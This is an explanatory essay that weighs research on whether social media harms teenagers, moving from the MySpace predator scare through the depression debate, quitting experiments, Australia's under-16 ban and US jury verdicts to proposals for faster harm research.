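In 2006 the most popular social network in the United States was MySpace, where teenagers posted photographs and messages on their profiles. News reports warned that paedophiles were using these profiles to find children. *Four Ways to Kill MySpace* (Jenkins, 2006) describes how the House of Representatives passed the Deleting Online Predators Act by 410 votes to 15. The bill, which the Senate never passed, would have made schools and libraries block social networks, wikis, forums and most other sites where people can talk to each other.

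In her 2008 paper *To Catch a Predator?*, Marwick called the alarm over MySpace a "technopanic" and compared it with a 1996 scare about online pornography. She argued that in both cases the media turned a few sensational stories into a general threat, which politicians used to justify sweeping laws. She also said that both scares had roots in legitimate concerns and that measuring the harm was not her main purpose. Her paper is therefore better evidence of how the bill came about than of how dangerous MySpace was.

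Janis Wolak and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire asked police about arrests for sex crimes that had begun online. Nearly all the victims were aged 13 to 17, and only about 5 per cent of the offenders had pretended to be teenagers. Most victims knew they were meeting an adult who wanted sex. NetFamilyNews cites research from the same university that found no evidence of predators using posted information to stalk or abduct anyone. Mangu-Ward's *MySpace = safe space* describes a task force of technology companies and state attorneys general whose report, at the end of 2008, also rejected the media's picture of an older man deceiving a young child.

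These were still crimes, but the usual advice that children should never post their name or school would have done little to prevent them. Other sexual dangers have grown since. In December 2022 the FBI said that criminals had blackmailed at least 3,000 American minors, mostly boys, over sexual images in the past year, and that more than a dozen of the victims had killed themselves. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions*, a February 2026 editorial in a medical journal, cites an Australian government study in which about 14 per cent of social media users aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behaviour.

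### From predators to depression

In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extended her argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). It has several parts:

- Teenage depression rose sharply from the early 2010s. About 12 per cent of American girls aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2010, and 29 per cent had one in 2021.
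- The rise began as teenagers acquired smartphones and Instagram, and several other English-speaking countries saw something similar.
- Girls use social media more than boys do, and their mental health got worse by more. Heavy users are also more depressed than light users.
- Phones can cause harm by cutting into sleep, attention and time with friends, and by encouraging girls to compare themselves with others.
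- A child who leaves social media alone loses touch with friends who stay, so families need a common rule, such as no accounts before 16.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and said that its main claim lacked scientific support. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Studies that followed children over time suggested that those who already had problems used social media more, or differently. She pointed to other possible causes of distress, including poverty, violence and the opioid crisis.

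Haidt replied that other countries had seen similar rises without America's guns or opioids, and that the economy was improving when the rise began. That is a fair answer to those explanations, but it does not show that social media was responsible. Some of the rise may also come from better detection, because American doctors began screening more girls for depression after 2011. The most recent figures also fit Haidt's argument poorly. Among American boys and girls combined, the rate of major depressive episodes fell from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024, although teenagers had not abandoned social media. The pandemic probably inflated the 2021 figure.

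Haidt's side also relies on testimony. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44 per cent of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Pew asked this only of parents who were at least somewhat concerned about teenagers' mental health, and teenagers gave the same answer half as often. Parents can see that a child is unhappy and always on the phone, but it is much harder to tell which came first.

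### Less than half of one per cent

The best-known evidence against a large effect comes from Amy Orben, who proposed the cycle of technology panics, and Andrew Przybylski, the Oxford psychologist who also studied violent games. In 2019 they analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Researchers can defensibly analyse such data in many ways, depending on which questions they count as measuring well-being and which differences between families they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of these analyses and reported the full range of results, so they could not pick a convenient one.

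Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with well-being than screen use did, and eating potatoes had one almost as strong. The link with being bullied was more than four times as strong as the link with screen use.

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that this average combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. When they reanalysed the same surveys in 2022, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between girls' social media use and poor mental health, which correspond to 1 to 4 per cent of the variation.

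Even 0.4 per cent is compatible with serious harm to some teenagers. If a fraction $p$ of teenagers are heavy users, and their well-being is on average $\Delta$ standard deviations lower than that of the others, heavy use accounts for this share of the variation:

$$R^2 = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users, and heavy use lowers well-being by a full standard deviation in one in twenty of them and has no effect on the rest. A drop that large would move someone from the middle of the range to about the bottom sixth. The average difference between heavy users and other teenagers would be only 0.05 standard deviations, and $R^2$ would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05², or about 0.06 per cent. Orben and Przybylski's upper figure is more than six times as large.

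A small effect on everyone could also matter. With equal numbers of heavy and light users, 0.4 per cent of the variation in mental health corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups. If 10 per cent of light users fell below a threshold for poor mental health, about 12.4 per cent of heavy users would, which is nearly a quarter more.

This arithmetic shows that a small average could hide serious harm, but not that it does. There is some direct evidence that social media's effects vary among teenagers. In 2020 Ine Beyens and colleagues repeatedly asked 63 Dutch teenagers over a week about their mood and recent social media use. After browsing, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent tended to feel worse, and the rest felt no different. The sample was small, and these were changes in mood over a few hours rather than depression.

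### Testing cause and effect

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college, so for about two years some American students had access and others did not. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) estimated its effect by comparing the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. This accounts for lasting differences between colleges, but it assumes that mental health would have changed at the same rate in both groups without Facebook.

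Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could explain roughly a quarter of the rise in severe depression among American college students over two decades. That calculation extrapolates a long way from a result for 2004 to 2006. Facebook then had no phone app or endless stream of video, and its users were adults, so TikTok's effect on a 13-year-old could be larger or smaller.

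Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media, or asked families to cut down on screens:

| Experiment | Participants | Change | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | More than 1,600 American adults | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | About 20,000 American adults | Six weeks without Facebook, compared with one | 0.06 |
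| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | About 15,000 American adults | Six weeks without Instagram, compared with one | 0.04 |
| Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues, 2024 | 181 Danish children from 89 families | Two weeks with at most three hours of leisure screen time a week | 0.53 |

The Danish result is much larger, but the families cut out nearly all screens, not just social media. The parents who rated their children's behaviour also knew which group their family was in. In the large American experiment, women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, as Haidt would expect, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

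Combining the trials' results has not settled the dispute. In 2025 Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies of giving up social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. The same year Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues combined 32 trials that restricted its use in various ways and found a small improvement. Haidt argues that the shortest trials mostly measure withdrawal, since people who have just given up a habit may feel worse for a few days.

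Some recent results are weaker evidence than they seem. In a study published in November 2025, young adults who gave up social media for a week reported 25 per cent fewer symptoms of depression. But they had chosen to take part and there was no control group, so some of them might have felt better anyway.

Studies that follow children over time also conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues reported in 2025 that when American children aged about 9 to 13 increased their social media use, their depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year. A rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers in Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression.

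Experiments on individuals may miss what happens when everyone uses a platform. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their friends stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their college leave. Someone who quits alone loses the group chat while their friends still socialise through it. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues therefore warn against treating small or null trial results as proof that concerns are overstated. Orben is helping to run a trial in Bradford, in northern England, that aims to limit social media for whole year groups of 12- to 15-year-olds, so that friends cut down together.

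### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. It covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies can be fined, but children and parents cannot.

Social Media Today reports that by March companies had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under Australia's social media ban, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. Meta's own total for the first year was 1.5 million teen accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Many of the accounts companies removed must have been duplicates or unused, because surveys of children show a much smaller change.

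The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compares the same 803 children just before the law took effect and about three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study of 408 teenagers over a similar period. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a third study, by James Cook and Deakin universities.

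| Study | Ages | Accounts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner | 10–15 | 52.4% had one before, 42.1% after | 85.9% before, 81.5% after |
| University of Newcastle | 12–17 | Some used fake or borrowed accounts | Over 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms |
| James Cook and Deakin | 14–15 | 105 of 136 kept or created one | Daily use similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024 |

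Few children had to trick the platforms to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had an account told the eSafety Commissioner's researchers that the platform had not asked their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. In the Newcastle study, use rose slightly among over-16s while it fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, so the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the before-and-after figures suggest.

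Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general well-being did not change measurably. These results hardly show that social media is harmless. Even if losing an account improved a child's well-being by half a standard deviation, a ten-percentage-point fall in account ownership would raise the average by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a survey of 803 children would probably miss. The eSafety Commissioner says the conditions for the law to have its intended effects are not yet in place.

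Norms showed early signs of changing. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. This is the collective change that Haidt hopes for, though news coverage of the law could also have caused it. But among parents whose children used social media, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

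Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator was investigating five platforms and that the government planned to double the maximum fine of 49.5 million Australian dollars. By October the regulator's guidance listed a maximum of 109.2 million (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026). In November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges to the ban, one from a rights group and one from Reddit (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

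Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey had moved towards similar laws by June 2026. Their plans show that the alarm has spread among politicians, but are not independent evidence of harm, because these governments were reading the same disputed research and watching Australia.

### What American juries decided

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, in a verdict worth $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before. The state had accused the company of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and Meta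 appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The jurors in the Los Angeles civil case decided what was more likely than not about one person. They could examine her history and the companies' conduct in more detail than any survey could, but they couldn't see how she would have fared without the apps. Their verdict doesn't show that social media harms the average teenager, though it could be right about her even if the average effect is small. If the verdict survives the appeal, it may matter mainly because many other families have sued, and companies may change their designs to avoid paying damages to them too.

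### Evidence that comes too late

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a large amount of online material about suicide and self-harm. A coroner concluded that the material had contributed to her death. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with her case because scientists were still debating whether online platforms harm people at all.

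Orben and J. Nathan Matias, of Cornell University, blame the delay in evidence on a loop, according to a University of Cambridge summary. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and withhold data, which leaves the work to independent scientists with far fewer resources. These scientists can't produce good causal evidence before the product changes. Governments then lack the evidence to regulate, so companies have little reason to pay for research. Orben's earlier model attributed the delay mostly to scientists starting again with each new medium, while this one attributes more of it to companies.

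Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta pilot study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, saying the method was flawed because participants already believed Facebook was bad for them. That criticism is reasonable, since nobody in such a trial can be given a placebo, but outside researchers could not assess it without seeing the study.

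Orben and Matias propose several remedies:

- Public registries would collect reports of harm, much as safety agencies collect reports of car crashes.
- Researchers would test safer designs while they were still studying the harm, once they had reached a "minimum viable" level of evidence. Panels of experts or members of the public would set that level, and it would fall if a company obstructed research.
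- An independent body would rank products by their potential for harm, as one already does for chemicals, to encourage companies to develop safer ones.

Registries can reveal a new danger quickly, but they can't show how common it is or whether the product caused it. A registry would have collected many reports of brain tumours among mobile phone users, for example, without showing whether phones caused them. Registries also miss harms that people don't notice, such as unknowingly paying a higher price than other customers, an example from Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), which Przybylski co-wrote, puts more emphasis on correcting the flaws in existing research before studies of children and AI repeat them.

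Lowering the standard of proof will produce more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a trial of a new design at one company, which is easy to reverse, but more if it leads to a national ban. Australia acted before the evidence was settled and is studying the results, which is close to what Orben and Matias recommend. But it introduced the rule everywhere on the same day. If some states had started a year later, researchers could have compared them with the others, as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

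### How the separate fears stand

Some of the narrower fears have better support than the claim about depression. In a 2023 experiment, 220 distressed Canadians aged 17 to 25 either limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut down felt better about their looks and weight. In a 2016 review covering about 125,000 children, those who used a device at bedtime had roughly twice the odds of sleeping too little, though poor sleep may also lead children to use their devices.

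"Addiction" is harder to judge because it has no agreed diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues tested self-control in about 2,000 American adults by paying them to use their phones less and letting them set limits on their apps. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This supports the complaint that people use social media more than they want to, even if few are addicts.

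| Fear | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predators pose as children and track victims through their profiles | Mostly a false alarm | Police cases rarely fitted this picture |
| Adults and criminals exploit teenagers sexually online | Right | Documented grooming and blackmail |
| Social media makes the typical teenager depressed | Not supported | Most average effects are close to zero or small |
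| It seriously harms a minority | Probably right | Individual cases and varied responses, but nobody has a reliable count |
| It caused most of the rise in teenage depression | Undecided, with weak evidence for "most" | The timing fits, but so could other causes |
| It worsens body image | Probably right for some, especially young women | A randomised trial, though not of young teenagers |
| It costs children sleep | Probably right | Consistent association and an obvious mechanism |
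| People use it compulsively | Partly right | Good evidence of overuse in adults, less of addiction |
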